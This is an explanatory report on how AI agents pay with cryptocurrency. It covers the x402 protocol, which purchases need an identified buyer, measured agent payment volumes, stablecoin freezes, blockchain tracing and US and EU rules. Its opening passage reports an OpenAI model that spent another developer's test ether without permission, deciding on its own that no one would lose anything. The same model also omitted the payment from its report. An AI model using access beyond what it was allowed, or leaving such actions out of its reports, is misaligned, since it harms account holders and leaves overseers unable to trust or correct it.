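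OpenAI discovered this 91 days later, on 25 September, while auditing earlier runs, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The company says it has since added protections to keep models off the live internet in similar tests. It also now monitors all model activity and alerts security staff if a model gets online without permission.

Engadget says the model hid the payment. The model's report did leave it out, but the published reasoning is about whether to spend the tokens and doesn't explain the omission. The model may have concealed the payment because it expected OpenAI to object, or it may have considered the fee too trivial to mention. Either way, anyone relying on the report wouldn't have known about the payment.

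OpenAI was concerned that the model had substituted its own judgement about likely harm for the account holder's permission. The recorded reasoning supports this, since the model itself raised the question of permission and settled it by deciding that nobody would lose anything of value.

That justification wouldn't have applied to real ether, so the incident doesn't show that the model would have taken money that someone could miss. The method would also probably have found very little on the main network. Anyone who knows a published phrase can take the money behind it, so real money is unlikely to stay there for long, and guessing the keys to other people's wallets would be hopeless.

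The same technical skill would work on the main Ethereum network, which accepts the same kind of signature. A model that found a real private key in an old log or an unprotected file could spend the funds it controls with almost the same steps. The incident is a single case, so it can't show how often a model would try this, and The Paypers notes that OpenAI doesn't intend its disclosures to indicate how common such behaviour is.

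## What can the wallet pay for, and what is out of its reach?

An agent with stablecoins in its wallet can swap them for other tokens, buy data, pay to use AI models, rent some servers and hire some people. It can't open a bank account, get a payment card or sign a lease by itself, because someone in each of those transactions has to know who the customer is. Some sellers fall between these two groups because they collect their money through a regulated payment company. These companies know who the seller is, but the information they require from the buyer ranges from none to an identity document number.

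Agents seem to have spent very little so far. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), from the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, counts about 199 million payments, worth $52.7 million in total, through x402, the most widely used protocol for purchases by software. It attributes only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month of that to agents.

### Buying one cent's worth of data

A web server answers each request with a status code, such as 404 for a missing page. The code 402, "Payment Required", dates from 1997, but for decades no payment system used it. In May 2025 Coinbase launched x402, a payment protocol that uses the code, and later handed it to a foundation with forty member organisations.

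Suppose an agent wants market data that costs one cent. Going by the example in *x402 Specification v2* and the sequence in Coinbase's *How x402 works*, the purchase takes eight steps:

1. The agent's software requests the data from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms: the amount (10,000 units, or one cent), the token (USDC), the network, the seller's address and a time limit of 60 seconds.
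3. The software signs an authorisation with the agent's private key. The authorisation contains both addresses, the amount, a start and end time, and a random number called a nonce.
4. The software repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
5. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that handles the blockchain side of the payment. The facilitator checks the signature, the agent's balance and the timing, compares the payment with the seller's terms, and simulates the transfer.
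6. The server prepares the data but doesn't send it yet.
7. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the USDC contract, which moves one cent from the agent's address to the seller's.
8. The server sends the data, with the transaction hash as a receipt.

The facilitator submits the transaction and pays the network fee, so the agent doesn't need any ether. The facilitator can't raise the amount or redirect the money, because the signature covers the amount and the recipient. According to Cloudflare's *x402*, the facilitator never holds the money. The USDC contract accepts each nonce only once, so nobody can reuse an authorisation. The authorisation in the specification's example expires after 65 seconds.

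Such small sales are possible because the fees are small too. Coinbase settles a seller's first 1,000 payments each month for free and charges $0.001 for each one after that, according to its *CDP Facilitator*. A seller with 10,000 one-cent sales in a month would take in $100 and pay Coinbase $9. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, puts the minimum fee on a card payment at about 30 cents, which is thirty times the price of the data.

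A seller doesn't always know the price in advance. The cost of an AI model's answer, for example, depends on its length. For these cases x402 has a second scheme, in which the agent authorises a maximum and the seller charges for what the agent used. Hardly anyone has used it. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found 11 addresses on the Base network that advertised the scheme. Together they had earned at most $1,040.63.

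The protocol protects the seller better than the buyer. Because payments are final, an agent that receives useless data can't get its money back unless the seller agrees. *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem payment-service decoupling. A seller can join the Bazaar, Coinbase's catalogue of x402 sellers, by completing one paid sale, and Coinbase warns buyers to treat it as "a catalog, not an endorsement". It recommends spending limits so that a bad listing can't empty the wallet.

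An agent can also pay twice for the same thing. If the network is slow to confirm a payment, the server may report it as pending. If the agent treats this as a failure and signs a new authorisation, that authorisation will have a different nonce, so the contract will accept both payments.

None of the eight steps requires the buyer's name. Whether one is needed anyway depends on the seller, and partly on where the seller receives the money. Coinbase tells sellers they can use a self-custodial wallet, a Coinbase Business account or an ordinary customer's deposit address at the exchange. The agent sees only an address, so it may be unable to distinguish a private wallet from an account at a regulated company. Even when the seller uses a private wallet, Coinbase can be the facilitator, and it then screens both parties' addresses.

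### Purchases without a regulated firm

Some purchases involve only the agent, the network and a smart contract. An agent can swap tokens in a trading pool, borrow against tokens it already has, or pay the network to install a program, as OpenAI's model did with someone else's test ether.

Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, expects agents to try out financial activity through smart contracts first, because a program can use them without a bank's account opening and identity checks. Gong adds that this doesn't make the contracts any safer.

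Almost everything an agent can buy this way is another entry on a blockchain ledger, and none of it keeps a computer running. Even for these purchases, a payment in USDC, unlike one in ether, involves a firm that can freeze balances.

An agent might also pay another agent to translate a document or check a contract for errors. If each holds its own key, neither needs an account anywhere. But the companies that supply the selling agent's computer and AI model may still know who pays for those services.

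### Sellers who take cryptocurrency directly

A company that sells data or computing power isn't a bank, so it usually has no general duty to identify its customers. If it accepts stablecoins at its own address, the agent can pay it without going through a payment company.

Most of what agents buy this way is for software developers, according to *The honest number behind AI agent payments* by Levine, who invests in cryptocurrency companies at a16z crypto. Levine lists browser sessions, generated images and web scraping (the automated copying of web pages), which costs one cent per query. The sellers also take cards, but x402 appeals because it lets a developer or an agent try a tool once without a subscription. Agents without an account can also buy blockchain data from Dune at $0.05 per credit through MPP, a similar protocol from Stripe and Tempo.

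Resellers matter more than any single product to what the wallet can buy. Levine describes a service that combines business contacts, map data and telephone listings from several companies and sells them for pennies per request to sales teams whose agents pay automatically. The reseller presumably has ordinary contracts with its suppliers, so an agent can use their data without becoming their customer. A reseller can also sell the output of a large company's AI model, or run a freely downloadable model on rented hardware and sell the answers. A supplier can still cut off a reseller, in which case all of the reseller's customers lose access too.

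Servers are a more important purchase for an agent, since it needs one to keep running. Some hosting companies take cryptocurrency, and Conway Cloud designs its service for agents. Some hosts ask only for an email address, while others collect a name, address and phone number from all customers, however they pay, or ask for a document when an order looks suspicious. A host can also close an account at any time.

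Domain names show the difference between payment and identity most clearly. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, contractually requires companies that sell .com names to collect each customer's name, postal address, email address and phone number, even if the customer pays in bitcoin. The seller generally has to confirm only that the email address or phone number works, so this check is much weaker than a bank's.

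### Hiring people

Some tasks need a person in a particular place. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents find and book people for errands such as collecting a parcel or taking a photograph. Clients can pay in stablecoins.

Hiring is potentially the most powerful purchase on this list, because a worker can do things the agent can't, such as go into a shop, talk to a receptionist and show an identity document. By hiring someone, an agent could in principle get something done that no seller would do for an unnamed program.

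An agent that hires a worker depends on somebody who can refuse, ask questions, keep the money or call the police. The worker also takes on the legal risk of whatever they do, so someone asked to sign a contract for an unknown client has good reason to say no. The agent may stay anonymous, but the worker probably won't, because most workers would have to sell the stablecoins through an exchange that knows who they are before they could spend the money in an ordinary shop.

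An agent that pays a worker in advance also can't reverse the payment if the worker doesn't turn up, and a worker who does the job first may not be paid. A smart contract can hold the money until the job is done, but it can't verify that a photograph shows the right building, so the two sides need a person, a company or another model to judge disputes. Freelance websites such as Upwork offer this kind of service to account holders.

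### Sellers who use a regulated processor

Many businesses would like to be paid by agents but don't want to manage a wallet. They can use a payment processor, which receives the cryptocurrency and credits the business's account. The processor has to verify the business's identity, but the information it needs about the buyer varies by processor and country.

Coinbase Business requires the least from a paying agent. On 23 July 2026, Coinbase began letting all its business customers accept payments from AI agents, according to Stablecoin Insider's *Coinbase Opens USDC Payments From AI Agents to All Business Customers*. A checkout has one web address for people and another for agents. Coinbase's *Build an x402-Paid API with Checkouts* says that the agent can pay without a payment page, a wallet pop-up or a person. Coinbase's *Accept x402 payments* lists the ordinary reasons for rejecting a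 payment as a bad signature, a wrong amount and an insufficient balance, none of which concerns identity.

A seller may still want the buyer's personal details. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Enables Businesses to Get Paid by AI Agents* (2026) reports that the same upgrade lets businesses collect a buyer's name, email and shipping address with the payment. A seller of physical goods needs a delivery address however the buyer pays. An agent can type in a name and address, but they prove little about who is buying unless the seller checks them.

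Stripe, one of the largest processors of online card payments, also supports x402. According to Stripe's *x402*, the agent pays to a deposit address that Stripe provides, then repeats its request. Stripe offers stablecoin payments to businesses in every US state except New York, and businesses elsewhere must apply by email.

Other processors ask for much more because of the travel rule, which requires cryptocurrency companies to record who sends and receives a transfer and to pass that information on. Coinify's *What is the Travel Rule?* explains that individual payers must give their full legal name, country, home address and date of birth before they can pay. For payments above €1,000 from a self-custodial wallet, payers must also show that they control the wallet, for example by signing a message with its private key, according to Coinify's *Travel Rule*.

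An agent could sign that message in a fraction of a second, but it has no date of birth, so it couldn't truthfully fill in the rest of the form as itself. It would have to give the details of its owner or the person it's buying for.

Confirmo's *Travel Rule* lets individual payers choose which of two sets of details to provide. BVNK's *Provide user information for payments* requires payer details for every payment, even the smallest. If a customer sends more than the seller requested and the total exceeds 3,000 currency units, BVNK holds the money until any missing details arrive.

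| Processor | What the payer has to provide |
|---|---|
| Coinbase Business | A valid signature and enough USDC, plus any contact details the seller chooses to collect |
| Stripe | A stablecoin payment to the deposit address |
| Circle, US and Singapore companies | No additional travel rule information for incoming payments |
| Coinify | Legal name, country, home address and date of birth, plus proof of control over a private wallet above €1,000 |
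| Confirmo | Name with date and place of birth, or name with home address and identity document number |
| BVNK | Travel rule details for every payment |

Circle's rules can seem arbitrary to a buyer because they depend on which of Circle's companies records the payment, regardless of where the customer is. An agent could therefore pay two sellers the same price for the same product and face different questions from each.

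The buyer doesn't always see these questions. Coinify lets a merchant send the customer's details itself, so the buyer can skip the form. That works when the merchant already knows its customers, so someone may have checked the buyer's identity even if the buyer never saw a form.

### Purchases that need an identified buyer

To send a bank transfer or use a card, an agent needs an account in the name of a person or company. Most large cloud companies also ask for a named account and payment by card or invoice. A landlord needs a tenant who can sign a lease and be held liable for unpaid rent. An employer has to register with the tax authorities before running a payroll. For medicines, firearms and other regulated goods, the law may require a check on the buyer regardless of how the buyer pays.

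Agents make many of these purchases on behalf of someone who has already passed the identity checks. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* distinguishes large purchases, such as booking a flight for a traveller, from tiny payments between programs. The large purchases resemble ordinary online shopping and use existing cards. Google, OpenAI and Stripe have created standards for them. Google's lets a seller verify that the user authorised the agent's purchase.

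Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent a substitute card number that works only within limits the cardholder has set. Zhang and colleagues point out that the card network still authorises each payment separately, which suits a hotel booking better than a thousand requests for data. Cards and stablecoins therefore currently serve different purchases, and those that suit cards come with a named cardholder.

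An agent that has no owner, or whose owner won't cooperate, can't use any of these schemes as intended. It could still pay a willing business or person to make the purchase, but it would then be relying on that party's name and permission.

### Shops that refuse agents

A shop doesn't have to sell to an agent just because the agent has a valid means of payment. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an assistant that could shop in a customer's Amazon account. The customers were identified and had cards on file. Amazon objected that the assistant posed as an ordinary browser and accessed its store without permission. Perplexity argued that an assistant acting for a customer should have the same rights as the customer.

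This dispute would be the same if the assistant paid in stablecoins. A shop may want to keep agents out because they ignore its advertisements, burden its servers or make mistakes that its staff have to fix. Many websites also try to detect automated visitors and block them before they reach a checkout.

Some website owners would rather charge automated visitors than block them. Cloudflare, which protects many websites from unwanted traffic, offers a product called Pay Per Crawl that lets them do this. An agent with money might then be able to pay for access to a site that used to block it. But the owner decides whether to sell access, and a large shop earns far more from its human customers than it could from selling page views to programs.

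### What the payment records show

x402 payments are public, so anyone can count them. It's much harder to tell who made them and why. On the blockchain, an x402 payment looks like any other authorised USDC transfer, as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out. Researchers therefore rely on lists of known facilitators. This choice makes a large difference: Ling and colleagues found $772 million in authorised transfers on Base, but only $44 million after they restricted the count to listed facilitators.

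The main published totals are fairly close in the number of payments but not in their value. TFTC reports Coinbase's own figures from April 2026, OpenZeppelin cites a report by the trading company Keyrock, and Visa uses data from the analysis company Artemis.

| Source | Period | Payments | Value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase, as reported by TFTC | To April 2026 | 165 million | $50 million | 30 cents |
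| Keyrock, as reported by OpenZeppelin | May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents |
| Visa, without identified wash and test payments | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Ling and colleagues, Base only | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| Hodge, three networks | May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |

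Hodge's total for September is only slightly above Coinbase's for April. The two may have counted differently, but the comparison suggests that not much money passed through x402 in the months between.

A typical payment is smaller than the averages suggest. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), citing the analysis company Chainalysis, reports that 87% of payments on Base were between 0.01 and 10 cents. A small number of much larger payments must account for most of the value. Visa's own totals give an average of about 14 cents, although it describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent.

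#### How many payments are real purchases?

Ling and colleagues give the most detailed answer. They couldn't use the usual signs of fake trading, such as identical payments at regular intervals, because an honest agent that pays a fixed price for each request produces the same pattern. Instead, they checked whether the money ever reached somebody else by tracing where each wallet's money came from and where the recipients sent it, and by grouping wallets that were evidently linked.

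| Where the payment went | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a group that no money left | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| To a linked wallet, in a group that some money left | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| To a wallet outside any group the researchers could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

In November 2025, three wallets made 27 million payments almost entirely to themselves, then all stopped within two seconds. In another case, somebody funded 337 wallets with $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments, worth $415,765 in total, to a single address, and 98% of the money went back to the original funder. The average payment was just over a cent, which is what a real purchase of data might cost.

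Faking payments is cheap because facilitators pay the network fees. Ling and colleagues calculated total fees of about $355,583 for all 136.7 million payments, or about a quarter of a cent each. So the number of payments is a poor measure of how many agents are buying things.

The 63.8% figure should be treated with more caution, because a company that manages wallets for many customers might also fund them from a single account, and its internal transfers could reflect real purchases that don't appear on the blockchain. To allow for this, Ling and colleagues give a range for independent commerce, from the $187,861 that demonstrably went from unlinked wallets to sellers in Coinbase's catalogue to at most $20.3 million of the $44.1 million. The true amount could be anywhere in that range, because some real sellers aren't in the catalogue.

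Levine shows how much a headline figure can shrink when checked against blockchain data. Bloomberg, using data from the x402 website, reported that agents had made $24 million in payments in 30 days. Blockchain data for the same period showed about $3 million. A filter from Artemis that removes money moving in circles cut this to $1.6 million.

#### How many of the buyers are agents?

A real purchase may not come from an agent, since a simple script can also use x402. Hodge first removed payments that addresses made to themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. About half the value, $25.6 million, remained. Hodge then applied two tests to the payers.

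The looser test counted a payer as a possible agent if its payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also required activity over several months, plus either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. Payers that passed the looser test accounted for 7.5% of the remaining value, or about $1.9 million, and those that passed the stricter test accounted for 0.6%, or about $154,000.

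The requirement for varied amounts is questionable because an agent that always buys the same one-cent search would fail both tests, and Ling and colleagues regard fixed prices as normal in this market. Hodge admits that the method may miss single-purpose agents, so the $1.9 million isn't a firm upper limit. Still, the purchases that researchers can positively identify are tiny by either method. Ling and colleagues' lowest figure, from a quite different method, works out at only about $20,000 a month.

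#### What are they buying?

FintecDaily reports that the use of AI models is the largest payment category on Base, followed by data and search. American wallets made 88.1% of the payments for models. FintecDaily connects this with the strength of American AI companies, but the figure describes the buyers, not the companies selling the models, and a wallet's nationality can only be estimated.

Hodge found a less stable market. In late 2025, much of the money was spent on creating speculative tokens, and there was a burst of payments to one AI analysis service. In the first half of 2026, most of it went to a single payment contract, and payments to AI services resumed in the middle of the year. Neither breakdown separates agents from scripts, so both are better evidence of what is sold through x402 than of what agents want to buy.

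The choice of sellers is also smaller than it looks. In June 2026, Coinbase's catalogue contained 25,163 offers on Base. Ling and colleagues traced them to 811 recipient addresses, of which 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10. Two websites had generated more than three-quarters of the listings and earned about $2,234 between them. When the researchers contacted the 910 servers behind the offers, only 474, about half, replied with a working request for payment.

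### Which purchases need a name?

The same product can fall into more than one category, depending on who sells it and how they get paid:

| Purchase | No regulated firm | Seller takes cryptocurrency directly | Seller uses a regulated processor | Identified buyer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token swaps and loans against tokens | Yes, through smart contracts | Not applicable | Not applicable | On an exchange |
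| Work by another agent | Yes, if both agents hold their own keys | Yes, if a company runs the selling agent | Yes, if that company uses a processor | No |
| Data, searches and web scraping | From other agents | Yes, from some sellers | Yes, from some sellers | For many subscriptions |
| Use of AI models | From other agents | From some resellers | From some resellers | Usually, for an account with a large AI company |
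| Servers | No | From some hosts | From some hosts | At most large cloud companies |
| Domain names | Only names that exist on a blockchain | From some sellers, with contact details | From some sellers, with contact details | Contact details, but rarely a document |
| Errands by people | No | Yes, from willing workers | Possible | On most established freelance websites |
| Physical goods | No | From a few shops, with a delivery address | From some shops, with a delivery address | At most large shops, some of which refuse agents |
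| Bank transfers and card payments | No | No | No | Yes |
| Rent and payroll | No | Rarely | Rarely | Yes |
| Medicines, firearms and other regulated goods | No | Not lawfully without the required checks | Not lawfully without the required checks | Yes, where the law requires it |

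## Who can freeze, trace or refuse an agent's money?

The company that issues a stablecoin can freeze it in any wallet, even one whose private key only an agent holds. Nobody has the same power over bitcoin, or over ether on the main Ethereum network. Investigators can trace all these currencies because the ledgers are public, and any firm an agent deals with can refuse its money. US and EU law puts most duties on those firms and few on people who hold their own keys. Neither has rules for AI agents that hold money.

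### How an issuer blocks an address

Circle controls a role in the USDC contract called the blacklister, which can block any address. The contract then rejects every transfer to or from that address. Circle can also pause USDC for everyone or replace the contract's code.

Suppose an agent has 500 USDC and some ether at one address, and Circle blocks that address. The ledger still shows 500 USDC, and the private key still produces valid signatures, but the USDC contract rejects every payment. The agent can still spend the ether, because the block exists only in the USDC contract. If the agent tried to buy data with USDC through x402, the facilitator's simulation of the transfer would fail, and the seller would not send the data.

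Circle can block only whole addresses, not particular tokens. If $5 of stolen money reaches an agent's wallet and Circle blocks the address, the agent loses the use of its entire USDC balance.

Tether, which issues the dollar stablecoin USDT, has a similar list, with two differences. According to *CeFi vs. DeFi* (2021), a blocked address can still receive USDT, so a customer who pays a blocked agent loses money that the agent can't use. Tether can also destroy the frozen tokens and then issue the same amount to a victim of theft. It had destroyed about 44 million USDT by 2021.

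Neither company needs the private key or the holder's name to do any of this. Blocking a shared address can also affect people who have done nothing wrong. If Tether blocked a trading pool, nobody with USDT in that pool could withdraw it.

### How much have the issuers frozen?

Tether has frozen more than $7 billion in USDT, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack*. It has returned about $1.2 billion of this to victims and law enforcement by issuing new tokens. Over a fifth of the total came from one theft. On 29 October 2026, attackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and Tether froze more than $1.5 billion of it within 30 minutes.

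The total for USDC is less certain. AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* counts about 372 blocked addresses holding $109 million by early 2026. After the Binance theft, Circle's chief executive said the company had frozen more than $800 million (Geo News, *Crypto platform Binance confirms major hack, more than $2.5bn frozen*, 2026). These add up to about $900 million, plus anything Circle froze in between. But *StableAML* (2026), a paper on detecting suspicious wallets, cites a figure from before the theft of more than $1 billion. AMLBot's count is easier to check because AMLBot publishes a dashboard based on the contract's records.

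| | USDC | USDT |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Circle | Tether |
| Can a blocked address send tokens? | No | No |
| Can it receive them? | No | Yes |
| Total frozen | At least $900 million, by adding AMLBot's count to the Binance freeze | More than $7 billion |
| When the company acts | When a legal process compels it | In line with US sanctions lists, and in cooperation with police |

The last row partly explains the difference in totals. ICIJ's *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say* describes a letter in which New York State prosecutors complained that Circle has refused police requests to freeze tokens without a court order. A thief can move stablecoins in seconds, far faster than police can get a court order. Circle acted quickly after the Binance theft, which suggests that the delay in ordinary cases comes from policy rather than technology.

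Circle's caution protects holders from hasty requests, but mistakes can still happen with a court order. In a sealed civil case in New York, Circle froze 16 wallets that businesses used for daily operations. One belonged to a bridge, a smart contract that moves tokens between blockchains for many users. AMLBot concludes that a manual check would have caught this, and that apparently none was made by the company that traced the money, Circle or the court.

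A business can hire a lawyer to contest a wrongful freeze on its wallet, and so can an agent's owner. An agent with no owner would have nobody to do this, since software can't bring a court case in its own name.

### Bitcoin and ether have no issuer

The Binance theft also shows the limits of freezing. Tether, Circle and two other issuers froze about $2.67 billion in stablecoins. The attackers still held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*. No company could block those coins. TRM Labs could only track them and alert other firms, according to its *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack*.

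Ether is easier to freeze on some networks than on others. Arbitrum is a separate network that processes payments more cheaply than Ethereum and records the results there. Its Security Council, a small elected group with emergency powers, froze 8,426 ether after a theft. An agent that keeps ether on such a network depends on the people who can change its rules.

On Ethereum itself, the companies that assemble blocks can decline to include a payment, but they can't stop others from including it. In late 2022, most new blocks left out transactions with a service under US sanctions. If 80% of blocks exclude an address, a payment from it waits five blocks on average, or about a minute. To stop the payment completely, nearly all block producers would have to keep excluding it indefinitely.

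Agents mostly use stablecoins, which a company can freeze. Wu (2026) explains in *Where AI meets blockchain* that agents need predictable prices, which bitcoin and ether lack. On the day Binance announced the theft, bitcoin fell by nearly 5% and ether by nearly 6%, while stablecoins kept their value. An agent holding $100 in ether for its server bill would have had about $94 left.

Language models' choices seem to reflect this trade-off. According to Wu, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which promotes bitcoin, gave 36 models 9,000 scenarios involving money. The models chose stablecoins for 53% of payment decisions but bitcoin for 79% of long-term savings decisions. The choices were hypothetical, so they don't show what an agent would do with real money.

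Some stablecoins have no freeze function. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Its *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) warns that freezes may push sanctioned users towards these coins. But they are much less common. Stablecoins backed by bank money made up 95% of the market's value in October 2025, and sellers that use x402 mostly ask for USDC. To spend its money easily, an agent therefore has to keep at least some of it in a form that a company can block.

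### How tracing attaches a name to an address

Before an issuer can freeze an agent's money, somebody has to find the right address. Analysts start by grouping addresses that one person or program probably controls. When a Bitcoin payment draws on several addresses, they can infer that those addresses have the same owner. But an ordinary Ethereum payment comes from a single address, so analysts there rely more on behaviour. They look for addresses that received their first ether from the same source, pay the same recipients or are active at the same times.

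Ling and colleagues used links like these to find groups of wallets that were sending x402 payments to each other. *StableAML* applies machine learning to the same problem, sorting wallets into types by their stablecoin transactions. Its evidence includes freezes and dealings with blocked addresses, which analysts of bitcoin or ether don't have.

Agents' wallets may be easier to group by owner than people's. A program that buys the same data from the same six sellers every ten minutes leaves a regular pattern. But the pattern could mislead an analyst, because two strangers who run the same free software might produce nearly identical records.

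A group of addresses gets a name when one of them deals with a firm that knows its customers. Suppose a developer withdraws 200 USDC from an exchange to an agent's new address:

1. The ledger shows a payment of 200 USDC from an address that analysts already know belongs to the exchange.
2. The ledger doesn't show which customer asked for it, so the police send the exchange a legal request with the transaction hash.
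3. The exchange finds the withdrawal in its own records and gives the police the customer's name.
4. The police can now connect that person to everything the address has ever paid or received, and to any other address in the same group.

A name found by tracing a payment may not belong to the person who controls the agent. Someone who traced the bitcoin in Truth Terminal's wallet might have reached Marc Andreessen, who only gave the agent the money. The ledger also doesn't show whether a person or a program signed a payment.

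Tracing is harder if the agent has never dealt with an exchange. The FATF notes that investigators then have no company to ask about the wallet. It suggests following the money to the point where someone converts it into ordinary currency, setting alerts for new activity, and combining blockchain data with public information and conventional police work. Investigators may do better to ask the companies that supply the agent's server or AI model. These companies can look up an email address, a payment card or the machine's location, none of which appears on the blockchain.

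Governments also trace cryptocurrency payments themselves. China bans most cryptocurrency activity, but its central bank runs a monitoring platform that labels wallets by type of risk and maps who has paid whom.

Tracing results are less certain than a bank's records. The FATF warns that analysis tools can miss sophisticated attempts to hide a trail, and that competing companies' findings are hard to compare because they use different categories. It advises investigators to use several tools and have trained people interpret the results. The frozen bridge shows what can happen when nobody checks a label.

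### What transaction screening catches

Transaction screening applies these labels before a payment goes through. For example, Coinbase checks transfers from its Agentic Wallets against the sanctions lists of the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) and for other signs of high risk. It also screens x402 payments when it is the facilitator.

An address is either on a sanctions list or not, but risk checks usually depend on exposure, which is how much of an address's money came from or went to flagged addresses. Exposure can be direct or pass through other addresses.

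In a Singapore case described by the FATF, two customers' wallets at a licensed payment company had received $5.9 million and $250,000 in USDT from a third wallet. That wallet had earlier received $200,000 from an address linked to terrorist financing. The company found the link by tracing the money one step past the immediate sender. At most, about 3% of the money the two wallets received came from the suspect address.

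Whether 3% is too much depends on the company's rules. A strict limit would stop many honest payments, since money passes through many hands, but a loose one would have missed this case. An agent that accepts payments from strangers has the same problem as those two customers, because it can't refuse an incoming transfer or see where all the money has been.

Screening works badly on a new address because the address is on no list and has no payments from which to calculate exposure. The screening company can treat it as safe, which lets through anyone who has just generated a key, or as suspicious, which shuts out every new customer. Screening works better after the first deposit, which links the address to the sender's history.

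Sanctions lists can also lag behind events. In April 2026, Tether froze more than $344 million at two addresses on information from OFAC and the police. The next day, OFAC added the addresses to its public list as belonging to Iran's central bank. Anyone who screened a payment to either address against that list on the day of the freeze would have found no match.

A bigger limitation for agents is that screening checks the address, not who is using it. An agent that spends money against its owner's wishes, or a thief with a stolen key, passes every check if the owner's address has a clean record. The OpenAI model that spent another developer's test ether would probably have passed too, since the only problem was that the model had no permission to use the account.

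### The United States

#### FinCEN's 2019 guidance

US rules on self-custodial wallets, which regulators call "unhosted" wallets, still rest on guidance from May 2019. In that guidance, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's anti-money-laundering agency, explained who counts as a money transmitter. Money transmitters must register, keep records, report suspicious activity and, in many cases, identify customers.

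A company that holds cryptocurrency for its customers is a money transmitter. A person who uses an unhosted wallet to buy goods or services for themselves is not, and neither is a company that only supplies the wallet software. FinCEN classifies a wallet by who owns the money, where it is stored, whether the owner deals directly with the payment network, and whether the company has total independent control over the money.

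The last test probably explains why Coinbase and Circle describe their agent wallets as non-custodial. Under FinCEN's guidance, a company also isn't a money transmitter if it only adds the second signature to payments from a wallet that needs two. So a company that can refuse every payment may still fall outside the rules, because it can't make a payment on its own.

The guidance covers software that moves money automatically, though it doesn't mention AI agents. If a program accepts money from one person and passes it to another, FinCEN can apply the rules to the program, its owner or operator, or both. An agent that buys data for its owner wouldn't meet this description, but one that collected money from customers and paid it out to others for a fee might make its owner a money transmitter, even if the owner approved none of the payments.

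In December 2020, FinCEN proposed stricter rules that would have required banks and cryptocurrency firms to report customers' transactions above $10,000 with unhosted wallets, and to record the other party's name and address for those above $3,000. The proposal never took effect.

Sanctions law applies more broadly than any of these rules. It covers everyone in the United States, and OFAC can fine a person who didn't know a payment was going to a sanctioned party. The owner of an agent that pays strangers takes on this risk with every payment.

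#### The GENIUS Act

The GENIUS Act, which became law on 18 July 2025, regulates companies that issue stablecoins in the United States. It takes effect by 18 January 2027 at the latest. It treats these companies as financial institutions and requires them to be able to freeze their tokens and to obey lawful orders to do so. Circle and Tether had built this ability before the Act required it.

FinCEN and OFAC (2026) proposed detailed rules in April and accepted comments until 9 June. The proposal distinguishes between two markets. In the primary market, customers buy tokens from the issuer or return them for dollars. The secondary market covers everything else, including a payment from one agent's wallet to another. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a law firm, explains how the duties differ:

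| Issuer's duty under the proposal | Primary market | Secondary market |
|---|---|---|
| Check the customer's background | Yes | No |
| Report suspicious activity | Yes | No |
| Be able to block, freeze and reject transactions | Yes | Yes |

An agent that earns USDC from other programs would be in the secondary market, where Circle wouldn't have to find out who runs it or report unusual payments, but would have to be able to freeze its balance. The proposal lets issuers decide how to build this capability, as Sullivan & Cromwell point out, and leaves other laws and court orders to determine when they must use it. The proposal also omits the Act's requirements for verifying customers' identities, according to Sidley's *FinCEN, Office of Foreign Assets Control Propose Anti-Money-Laundering Program and Sanctions Requirements*, so the rules for the primary market are also incomplete.

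The Act mentions artificial intelligence only as a way for financial firms to detect crime. Its limits on who may offer stablecoins don't apply to direct transfers between two individuals or to transactions through a wallet that an individual controls. An agent isn't an individual, though a payment it makes on a person's instructions could reasonably count as that person's own. The Act doesn't address agents that act without anyone's instructions.

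### The European Union

The EU's version of the travel rule, its transfer-of-funds regulation, has applied to cryptocurrency since 30 December 2024. It covers every transfer through a cryptocurrency firm, however small, but exempts transfers between two self-custodial wallets that involve no such firm.

If a customer sends more than €1,000 to a self-custodial wallet, the firm must also assess whether the customer owns or controls it. Suppose a developer in Paris withdraws €1,500 from an exchange to an agent's wallet. The developer can prove control by signing a message if the key is on their laptop, but can't truthfully claim control if the key exists only inside an enclave. The exchange then has to treat the wallet as somebody else's. The regulation doesn't forbid the payment in either case, but the exchange may refuse to make it.

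A second regulation, on money laundering, applies from 10 July 2027. It bans cryptocurrency firms from offering anonymous accounts and from handling coins designed to hide transactions. The ban doesn't cover companies that make self-custodial wallets if they have no access to the money. Cryptocurrency firms must also reduce the risks of dealing with such wallets, for example by verifying the other party's identity or asking where the money came from.

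In 2023, members of the European Parliament proposed capping cryptocurrency payments at €1,000 where the seller couldn't identify the customer. The final text of the regulation caps only cash payments, at €10,000, so a shop can still accept stablecoins from an unidentified agent unless other rules require a check.

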